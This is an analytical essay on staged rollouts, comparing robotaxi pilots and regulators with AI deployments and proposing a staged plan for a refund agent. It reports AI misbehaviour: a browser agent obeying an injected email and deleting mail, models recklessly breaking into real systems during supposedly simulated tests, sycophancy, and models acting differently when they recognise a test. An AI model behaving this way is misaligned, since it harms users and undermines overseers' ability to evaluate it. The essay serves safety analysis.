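Even with a complete log, someone has to decide whether a pilot's results are good enough. That decision is easier to trust if the standard was set before the results came in and the person applying it could judge the pilot a failure without serious harm to their own interests.

### Shuttle projects that could hardly fail

Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, launched a driverless shuttle on its campus in June 2018, then wrote the report on it. Its stated aim was to learn about the challenges and opportunities of such a service and how people interact with it (Mcity, 2020). That is a reasonable aim for research, but almost any result would meet it. Researchers can learn as much from a shuttle that nobody trusts as from one that everybody likes, so meeting the aim does not help a city decide whether to buy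 more shuttles.

Many projects surveyed their riders. *Survey Research for Automated Shuttle Pilots* (Machek and Peirce, 2021), a report for the Federal Transit Administration, explains why the answers are poor forecasts. The routes are short and easy, rides are often free, and an attendant on board can strongly influence how the trip feels. Most shuttles run where there was no service before, so riders may be grateful for any transport at all. Like Waymo's early riders, people who try the shuttles are often enthusiasts, while people with disabilities or low incomes, who might benefit most, may be missing from the sample.

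A pilot can score well because of a weakness. The Mcity shuttle averaged 10 miles per hour, and riders liked this because it seemed less risky. But riders and non-riders also said the low speed made the shuttle less useful, and the improvement they rated highest was more speed. A faster shuttle would be a different experience, and Machek and Peirce suggest surveying people again once vehicles reach their intended speed.

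Surveys can still show whether riders accept and trust the vehicle. Machek and Peirce recommend also asking people who chose not to ride and comparing the answers with records of what the shuttle did. They also cite researchers in Berlin who suggested measuring how often people use a shuttle instead of asking whether they would use one. UNC Charlotte's shuttle did badly by that measure because it was often empty.

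A sponsor doesn't always evaluate its own project favourably. North Carolina ran its own shuttle programme and chose not to expand it. But the state had no vehicles to sell, and its transport department's survival did not depend on the shuttles.

### Uber's deadlines

Uber's self-driving division had more to lose. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing it, according to *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Matousek's summary of New York Times reporting. He planned to take a test ride around April 2018. The division was also working towards a driverless service by the end of that year, which he confirmed after the Tempe crash in an interview quoted in Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*.

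The clearest sign that deadlines affected testing is that Uber went from two people per car to one. Matousek writes that Uber made the change around October 2017, as it prepared to launch a service "as quickly as possible". Its total test mileage grew from one million that September to more than three million by the crash the following March. Some employees warned managers that a person alone might find it harder to stay alert. Uber replied that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not for safety.

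The link to the car's emergency braking is weaker. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees, reported that a November 2017 planning document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off hard braking and swerving. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the safety driver did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Both motives are plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show that the demonstration caused the change.

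Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", since a focus on miles driven without human help can discourage takeovers. Former employees also blamed bonuses paid for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said that only a few people had received them and that it had ended them. Safety drivers had a separate bonus scheme, whose criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Uber's self-driving division had a technical safety team but no formal safety plan and no manager for operational safety.

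Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who managed Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed a warning to senior managers. He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles" (Fortune, 2018). He blamed both the software and the people operating it. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85 percent and still get the safety data it needed. If he was right, most of the fleet was putting the public at risk while adding little useful safety data.

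### Growth targets at Cruise

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had said the company was on a path to $1 billion in revenue. People who attended management meetings told Welch (2024) that he wanted to establish the service in cities across the country before Waymo did (*GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*).

After a collision and a mass stall in June 2022, General Motors executives, including general counsel Craig Glidden, asked whether Cruise's processes were robust enough. Cruise staff debated running fewer cars in parts of San Francisco, but Vogt dismissed the concerns, Welch's sources said. After the dragging in October 2023, engineering and safety staff asked about grounding the whole fleet, but Vogt called the crash extremely rare and decided against it, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

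Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and Vogt did not respond to requests for comment. If the sources are right, Cruise considered a smaller fleet and Vogt, its chief executive, chose growth. That would not show that pressure to grow caused the failures. Fewer cars downtown would probably have blocked fewer buses and fire engines. Halving the fleet would also have roughly halved the chance of a crash like the one in October, but the remaining cars would still have responded to a collision in the same faulty way.

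### The vote in August 2023

In December 2022 Cruise asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It planned to start with 100 cars and add more as it saw fit, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023). The city wanted the commission to keep the service out of downtown and peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps.

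The city had counted 101 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars in the last seven months of 2022 and 154 in the first four months of 2023. It also had 18 written reports from the fire department, most about Cruise. In its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission agreed that unplanned stops and intrusions into emergency scenes were hazardous. But it called the city's incident reports "anecdotes" and said they were not enough to change its conclusions.

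The commission's rules explain much of this. They required Cruise to have a DMV permit and a complete, reasonable plan for passenger safety, but set no threshold for the cars' past performance. The commission declined to limit the fleet because it left the cars' technical safety to the DMV. San Francisco replied that the DMV's approval set only an upper limit, which the commission could lower. The commission had no criterion for blocked fire engines, so it is hard to say how many would have led it to refuse approval.

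The two sides also argued over crashes. The city counted four crashes with injuries in about 790,000 miles, or 5.1 per million, and concluded that Cruise's rate was about six times the national average of 0.8 injuries per million miles. The commission objected that the mileage was too small and that the national average includes much easier roads. It added that three of the four Cruise cars had a safety driver on board, and that other road users had hit three of them from behind.

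The objection about roads is the strongest. Four crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4 to 13 per million miles, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with the national average. But Cruise's rate is lower than the 7.91 per million miles that Waymo estimates for human drivers in San Francisco.

The commission itself relied on even less evidence. It said it was "encouraged" that Cruise had reported only five collisions and no injuries under its driverless deployment permit. The city matched those collisions to 87,283 miles of driving. At the rate Waymo estimated for human drivers, they would have about an even chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. Yet the commission had dismissed data unfavorable to Cruise as covering too few miles, even though those data covered nine times as many.

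On August 10 the commissioners approved the expansion by three votes to one. Genevieve Shiroma, who had praised the first fare-charging permits in 2022, voted against it. Consumer Watchdog, which criticized the decision, notes in *The California Public Utilities Commission Oks Driverless Expansion Despite Incomplete Safety Record* that one of the three who voted for it had been a lawyer for Cruise. His former job is a reason for scrutiny, but it doesn't show what influenced his vote. Commissioner John Reynolds, who supported the technology, acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023).

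Eight days after the vote, and one day after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV limited Cruise to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Hull (2023) called this an order, but the DMV's statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet* describes a request that Cruise agreed to. California could evidently limit a fleet, but it did so only after a passenger had been hurt.

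### The failures nobody had to report

Six weeks before the vote, SFMTA's *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023) explained that better evidence did not exist because California's reporting rules predated driverless service in San Francisco and left out many of the problems it caused.

| Event | State reporting rules in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Crash | The DMV did not require reports under commercial permits, nor the CPUC under pilot permits |
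| Pick-up or drop-off away from the kerb | The CPUC required reports, but only under commercial permits |
| Unplanned stop in the road | No state requirement |
| Erratic or unlawful driving without a crash | No state requirement |

Federal rules required crash reports, but state and federal records gave different totals. Even required data could be useless. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported no pick-ups or drop-offs more than 18 inches from the kerb, although the city said stops in travel lanes appeared to be the norm. Waymo's figure was redacted.

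The city had to rely on emergency calls, staff reports and social media. About 80 percent of the Cruise incidents happened between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. The city could not tell whether the cars struggled in the dark or simply drove more at night. Mileage by hour, which Cruise should have been able to supply, would have helped settle this.

San Francisco proposed that companies report every unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that needed remote or in-person help. The companies questioned whether collecting such data was feasible, and Cruise argued that existing reports were sufficient. The city pointed out that 920 of its own transit vehicles already carried a system that saved video after events such as harsh braking.

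In 2024 the DMV proposed new reporting requirements for commercial permits, which SFMTA (2024) welcomed. The DMV was still revising the rules in December 2025 (SFMTA, 2025). San Francisco's 2023 proposal would have covered stops that a remote assistant resolves, but the DMV's 2026 count of immobilizations leaves them out.

### What Cruise told officials about the crash

After the DMV suspended its permits in October 2023, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators about the dragging. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise published the report in January 2024.

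More than 100 Cruise employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let the "video speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud in the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, and Cruise employees said they had discussed the dragging fully with the city's police, fire and transport departments.

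Journalists saw a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Early news stories had blamed Cruise and left out the driver who hit her first. Cruise's leaders became "fixated" on correcting this while the company was trying to expand. Quinn Emanuel also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them.

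That last finding should be read with caution, because the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors and it did not interview the regulators. The firm could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and some former employees did not speak to it. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the report contains almost nothing about General Motors' role, although Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only at General Motors' urging. He also argues that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally, because it decided not to correct its first statement. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

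Whatever Cruise's staff intended, regulators depended on the company for evidence about its own worst failure. Officials deciding whether its cars could stay on the road had to spot the dragging in a video, and two people familiar with the footage told Insurance Journal that it was easy to miss.

### The cost of waiting

According to Highways News' *San Francisco*, Cruise responded to the fleet cut by pointing out that more than 100 people die on American roads every day. The argument behind this response is serious. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, compared introducing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In most of its scenarios, waiting led to more deaths.

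The basic calculation is

lives saved per year = road deaths per year × share of miles automated × reduction in the death rate

With 36,500 road deaths a year, cars that drove a tenth of all miles and were 10 percent safer would save about 365 lives a year. A five-year wait would lead to more than 1,800 avoidable deaths, even if the cars that eventually arrived were much better.

The argument depends on the cars being safer when they are introduced, which nobody could establish for Cruise in August 2023. It also depends on early crashes not setting the technology back. Less than three months after the vote, Cruise had lost its driverless permits in California and stopped its fleet nationwide.

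A short delay would also have caused few deaths directly. If 300 cars each drove 80 miles a night and never killed anyone, they would prevent about one death every ten years. A six-month pause would do more harm if it also delayed every later stage by six months, since a mature industry might save thousands of lives in that time. But the commission could have asked for data on unplanned stops when it issued the first permit in June 2022, and Cruise could have kept driving while collecting the data.

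## Have staged rollouts of AI agents shown the same patterns?

Cruise needed the state's approval to expand, but a company that releases an AI system usually picks the measures itself and decides alone whether to go on to the next stage. Two chatbot releases are useful early cases because their developers tested the chatbots on small groups first and later explained what had gone wrong. Neither chatbot was an agent, since both mostly answered the people who wrote to them.

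### Two chatbots

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list on February 7, 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that such behavior would have been impossible to discover in the lab. But some members of the public had already used a test version. In November 2022 one of them complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude and hostile, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out after the launch.

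So the failure occurred in the pilot. It isn't public whether the people who approved the launch knew of the complaint, so the failure was either present but not recorded, or seen and carried forward. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke such replies, and on February 17 it adopted a simple, partial remedy by limiting sessions to five questions.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before the release. After automated tests and trials by expert staff, the company gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,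 side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at this stage. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

People often approve of answers that agree with them, so sycophancy could raise the score. An A/B test with ten times as many users would have made the score more precise but no less misleading. In the user trial, then, sycophancy was "present but not recorded". The testers' unease was a partial record of it, and the software developer Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling them. OpenAI could have taken a few more days to find out what the testers had noticed, although "slightly off" is too vague for an engineer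 to act on, and a company that cancelled every launch over such a remark would cancel some good ones.

OpenAI suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Waymo's school bus fault also came from a change that interacted badly with existing software.

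OpenAI reacted much faster than Waymo. By Sunday, April 27, it knew the update wasn't working as intended, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollout took only two days. Most of the monitoring came after everyone had the update, so the gradual rollout gave little protection.

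### A browser agent and its attackers

An agent that can click and type may do more damage than a chatbot. In August 2025 Anthropic started a pilot of a browser agent that could read a user's email, fill in forms and click links. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them. In one test, the agent read an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's mail without asking.

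Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gave attack results for the first stage, and the company published new ones at each expansion.

| Release | Who could use it | How Anthropic tested it | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 123 test cases | 23.6% before new defences, 11.2% after |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker that adapts its attempts | 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
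| 2026, general release | Everyone on a paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models |

Willison called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate". The figure comes from attacks on an experimental mode in which the agent acted without asking. By default, users had to confirm high-risk actions such as purchases, so Anthropic relied on users much as Uber relied on its safety drivers.

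The three tests differ, so the drop in the last column isn't a reliable measure of the improvement. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retested Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, against the newer attacks. Those attacks succeeded 16.7 percent of the time, about twelve times the rate published when Anthropic released the agent to all Max subscribers.

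The safeguards held up especially badly against the newer attacks. In the November test they had cut the attack success rate from 8 percent to 1.4 percent, according to Anthropic, but this time they cut it only from 17.6 percent to 16.7 percent. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning settings and its grading method, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the safeguards seem to have worked mostly against the kinds of attack Anthropic already knew about.

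The choice of attacks creates the same selection effect, which also limits what we can conclude from another result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each on models with newer safeguards, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Ten repeats of one attack provide little evidence about a different attack, so the relevant sample is the 72 scenarios. That puts the upper bound on the failure rate for a new scenario at about 4 percent, compared with about 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent. Even the 4 percent bound holds only if the 72 scenarios are typical of what attackers will try.

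The pilot's users were a selected group too. Anthropic wanted trusted people whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive. It advised them to start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones, and it blocked some categories of site. These precautions protected users but also kept the agent away from the sites where an attacker would have had the most to gain.

Attackers may also have had little reason to write a trap for 1,000 people, and would have far more reason once millions use the agent. If so, the failure rate rises with the number of users, and the formula for rare failures, which assumes a constant rate, would be too optimistic. This effect is plausible but undocumented for the browser agent, since none of Anthropic's three announcements reports the number of real attacks on its users. Vehicles have no close counterpart, because people don't deliberately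 make junctions more dangerous when more robotaxis arrive.

Prompt injection was a known problem before the pilot, and it was only partly fixed when Anthropic widened access in November. That day, the company wrote that a 1 percent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk." Cruise also expanded its service with a known problem, stranded cars, but Anthropic had at least published a failure rate that others could criticise.

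### People who approve an agent's actions

A person who approves an AI agent's actions has the same job as a safety driver. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests.

That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request on screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

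That puts m in the masking formula at about 86 percent, compared with about 41 percent for Waymo's safety drivers in Phoenix. The testers caught so little that they would have made the agent look only 1.16 times safer than it was. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, because the testers could read a command for as long as they liked, while Waymo's drivers often had a second or two to act.

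Testers also became less attentive with practice, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is automation complacency again, the best documented parallel between agents and vehicles. But the later figure may overrepresent testers who click through quickly, because they reach 50 requests sooner. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer with a real database at stake might read more closely.

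Anthropic ran the study to compare auto mode with people. In auto mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a person and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. That is a strong argument against keeping a person in the loop just for appearances. But 110 dangerous commands got past both. Different people overlook different things, whereas an automated check that misjudges a command will probably misjudge it in every session. That is plausible here, but the published study doesn't test for it.

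Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans from August 14, 2026, and announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps that October. It has a commercial interest in the result, since customers on its team and business plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. Its evidence from real use is also weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But it did measure what its human reviewers caught before it removed them. Outsiders need that figure most, and they rarely get it for robotaxis.

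Experienced users were already more often letting agents act without approving each step. According to Blockchain News, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40 percent by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

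Users may have become complacent, or they may have moved from checking every step to watching the whole task and stepping in when it went wrong. The August data give some support to the second explanation. Users rejected only 3 percent of single commands but 39 percent of the plans that Claude showed them, so they evidently read some things before they clicked. But many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than danger.

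Automatic approval may also have risen because manual approval was the default and some users changed the setting to suit themselves as they got to know the product, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier. Users who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the agent from the start. Interruption counts have the same weakness as disengagement counts, because they don't show whether the user prevented an accident or had a better idea.

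### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and scan their face with a phone, and the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages Nolla announced.

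| Stage | Patients | Who checks the prescriptions | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each one before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a rule that excludes certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. A critical failure sends the whole service back to full physician review. Utah's requirements are stricter in this respect than California's driverless testing rules, which have no such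 automatic limits.

However, the samples are small. By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 3 percent, and 500 show that it is probably below 0.6 percent. A service could handle its first 500 patients without an error and still make 600 such errors among 100,000.

The gate also allows some disagreement. The AI passes if physicians disagree with 5 of its first 100 prescriptions, although its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10 percent. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 7 percent has a 29 percent chance of passing.

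For acne creams, that may be good enough. Most mistakes would mean a rash or a treatment that doesn't work, and patients can message a physician at any time. The early stages provide much weaker evidence about rare, serious harm. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 will. Checking a random sample of prescriptions after that won't help much. With 1,000 prescriptions a month and one dangerous mistake among them, a 10 percent sample would catch a dangerous mistake about once every ten months, so safety in stage 3 depends mostly on patients reporting side effects.

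Acne treatments also often take two or three months to work, so Nolla could pass the first gate before anyone knows whether the first patients' skin has improved.

Masking is less of a problem in Utah than it was in the robotaxi pilots, because each disagreement between the AI and a physician is recorded as evidence about the AI. Many safety drivers' takeovers were only counted in a total. Still, the physicians check a prescription that the AI has already written, and Anthropic's testers show how easily approval becomes a habit. Having two independent reviewers reduces that risk, but they probably can't catch a patient's error, such as a wrong answer about pregnancy, if they work from the same questionnaire and photos.

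The company seems confident of the outcome. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". He hopes to extend it to patients as young as 13 if the data support it. The current pilot admits only adults, so its results would provide little evidence of how well younger teenagers describe their symptoms or follow instructions.

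An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, has a longer record. Its AI renews prescriptions that a physician has already written, and it covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After about three months, every renewal still needed a medical practitioner's authorisation. The state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also notes that outside testers had found weaknesses a malicious user might exploit.

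In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot because they worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it could not resolve concerns about what would happen once physicians no longer checked renewals beforehand.

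The state has since tightened the requirements for entering the second phase. Originally, Doctronic could apply to advance after 250 prescriptions across all 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 per drug, so a few common drugs could have supplied nearly all the evidence. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions. This addresses the selection effect, and a clean record would suggest an error rate below about 1.2 percent for that group. The state also removed two drugs from the list. It made these changes while physicians were still checking everything, when corrections are easiest to make.

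### A test that reached real systems

Utah could be sure which stage its pilots were in, but Anthropic could not in four incidents that it disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

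The failure was partly the testers' mistake and partly the result of the models' behavior. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide this.

That recklessness might have gone unnoticed if the test had stayed closed. The assignment was to break into a simulated company, so the same actions would have counted as success, and there would have been no real surroundings for the model to misjudge. Telling a driving system that the pedestrians are dummies doesn't make it brake later, but what an agent is told about its situation may affect how carefully it acts. Simulation results may therefore transfer less well to real use for agents than for cars. The four incidents make that plausible but are too few to show how large the effect is.

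An AI company also deploys a model when it uses the model for its own research, even if no customer can use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. He described the wait as an experiment, and it is too new to have produced results.

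Two weeks would have been long enough to notice GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI noticed in about two days, when hundreds of millions of people were using the model. But a rare failure that appears about once a month has a 63 percent chance of not appearing in 14 days, and the chance is higher if few people use the model in that time. The wait doesn't require a minimum amount of use, so its value depends on how hard Anthropic's staff test the model during those two weeks.

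## How should an AI agent's rollout be staged so that it reveals failures?

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle its refunds. Every day the shop gets about 1,000 requests for refunds of $50 or less, 100 for refunds between $50 and $200, and 10 for larger ones. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. A serious error is paying someone who isn't owed a refund, refusing someone who is, or revealing another customer's details. The shop will tolerate one serious error in 1,000 cases. These figures and the later ones for this shop are invented.

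By the rule of three, the shop needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to be 95 percent confident that the agent meets this limit. The agent has to handle these cases without help, and someone has to check each one afterwards, which takes 250 hours at five minutes a case.

| Stage | Share of requests | Largest refund | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | All, with no effect on customers | None paid | Employees decide without seeing the agent's answer |
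| Approval | 10% | $50 | An employee approves each decision first |
| Unassisted | 10% | $50 | An employee rechecks each decision afterwards |
| More customers | 50% | $50 | An employee rechecks each decision afterwards |
| Larger refunds | 50% | $200 | An employee rechecks each decision afterwards |
| Fewer checks | 50% | $200 | An employee rechecks a random sample |

### Decide what counts as a failure

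When California's commission voted on Cruise's expansion, it had no criterion for blocked fire engines. Before the agent handles its first request, the shop should decide which failures to look for and how to detect each one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes this step in a checklist for organisations because the most important failures may differ between fields.

| Failure | How the shop would find out |
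|---|---|
| Pays a refund that isn't owed | Employees recheck payments against order records |
| Refuses a refund that is owed | Employees recheck refusals, since many customers give up without complaining |
| Pays twice | A nightly program matches payments to request numbers |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message | Testers send such messages, and engineers search the logs for others |
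| Reveals another customer's details | A program searches replies for data from other accounts |
| Leaves customers waiting for an employee | The queue records every wait |

Customer satisfaction is not on the list because it would mislead. People who get money they aren't owed will probably rate the agent highly, much as ChatGPT's users liked the sycophantic update. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and evaluates them mainly by satisfaction and by how many customers need no human help. Those are sensible measures for an agent that tells people where their new card is, but neither would reveal a wrong payment.

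Nubank also uses AI judges to score conversations. After tuning, four of the judges agreed with the bank's analysts in 73 to 89 percent of test cases. Even the best would misjudge about 330 of the shop's 3,000 cases, far more than the roughly three serious errors the limit allows. Such a judge can pick out suspicious cases for an employee to read, but it can't establish that the rest are free of errors.

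### Let the agent decide without acting

In shadow operation, the agent works on real requests but its decisions have no effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a passive test, in which the new system records what it would have done while the old one stays in control. The shop's agent gets 1,000 small requests a day, so it can work through 3,000 in three days without putting any customer at risk.

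When the agent and the employee disagree, another employee works out who was right. That person should also recheck some cases where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline" in its plan. Shadow mode reveals problems such as missing data, needless handovers and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. For instance, a refund clerk may allow for a returns database that runs two days late.

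Shadow results are incomplete, though. The customer is talking to the employee, so the agent can't ask its own questions. Fraudsters also have no reason to attack an agent that can't pay.

The agent may also notice that its actions have no effect, and AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it demonstrated this in earlier work with OpenAI. Engineers who test cars rarely have to worry about this. The shop can make the test harder to recognise by having the dummy payment tool return the same confirmations as the real one, and then compare the agent's first live decisions with its shadow decisions on similar requests. That comparison could still miss a difference, so shadow cases shouldn't count towards the 3,000.

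### Log what the reviewers correct

In the approval stage, employees can mask the agent's errors, as safety drivers can mask a car's. Suppose the agent makes ten serious errors in 3,000 cases and the reviewer catches nine. Customers experience one error in 3,000 cases, well within the shop's limit of one in 1,000. But the agent's own error rate is one in 300, more than three times the limit. A manager who looked only at the errors that reached customers might remove the reviewer, and ten times as many would then reach them.

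Even if no error reaches a customer in 3,000 reviewed cases at this stage, the agent's own error rate could still be as high as about one in 100. If the shop counts only the errors that get past the reviewer, it would need 30,000 cases without one to show that the agent meets the limit. If it also counts the serious errors that the reviewer corrects, about 3,300 cases without an error of either kind are enough.

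Each correction therefore needs a note of what would have happened without it. This is easier for the shop than it was for Waymo with its takeovers, because the shop's log shows the amount and the account, and so exactly what the agent would have paid. Corrections in the middle of a conversation are harder to assess, since nobody knows what the customer would have written next.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends recording every reasoning step, tool use and observation, and keeping the records at least until the rollout ends. Such a log records the agent's work more completely than a car's sensors record a street, but it won't show facts the agent couldn't observe, such as whether a returned kettle was really broken.

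The shop also needs evidence for the 90 percent figure. It can plant wrong decisions among the real ones, with the payments blocked, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 90 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 82 and 95 percent. The shop has to keep planting errors throughout the stage, because reviewers may become less careful with practice, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did.

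### Count cases, not weeks

At 10 percent of requests, the unassisted stage takes at least 30 days to reach 3,000 cases. Nubank starts each new version of its agent at 1 percent of traffic, then increases the share. That works for a bank with more than 100 million customers, but at 1 percent the shop would need 300 days to collect 3,000 cases. Two weeks would give it 140 cases, enough to rule out only error rates above about one in 47. *The Integrator Advantage* proposes a 90-day plan for a company's first agent. The plan is useful for setting a budget, but 90 days at 1 percent of the shop's requests would rule out only error rates above one in 300.

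If the agent makes one serious error and the shop leaves it as it is, the shop now needs about 4,750 cases in total with no second error. If the shop changes the agent to fix the error, it has to start again from zero, because the earlier cases tested a different version.

The shop should decide in advance whether to allow the extension to 4,750 cases, because a shop that keeps adding cases until the results look good will eventually pass almost any agent. Without the extension, an agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, has only a 74 percent chance of passing. The extension raises that to 93 percent. It also raises the chance of passing an agent exactly at the limit from 5 to nearly 8 percent, which seems a fair trade-off.

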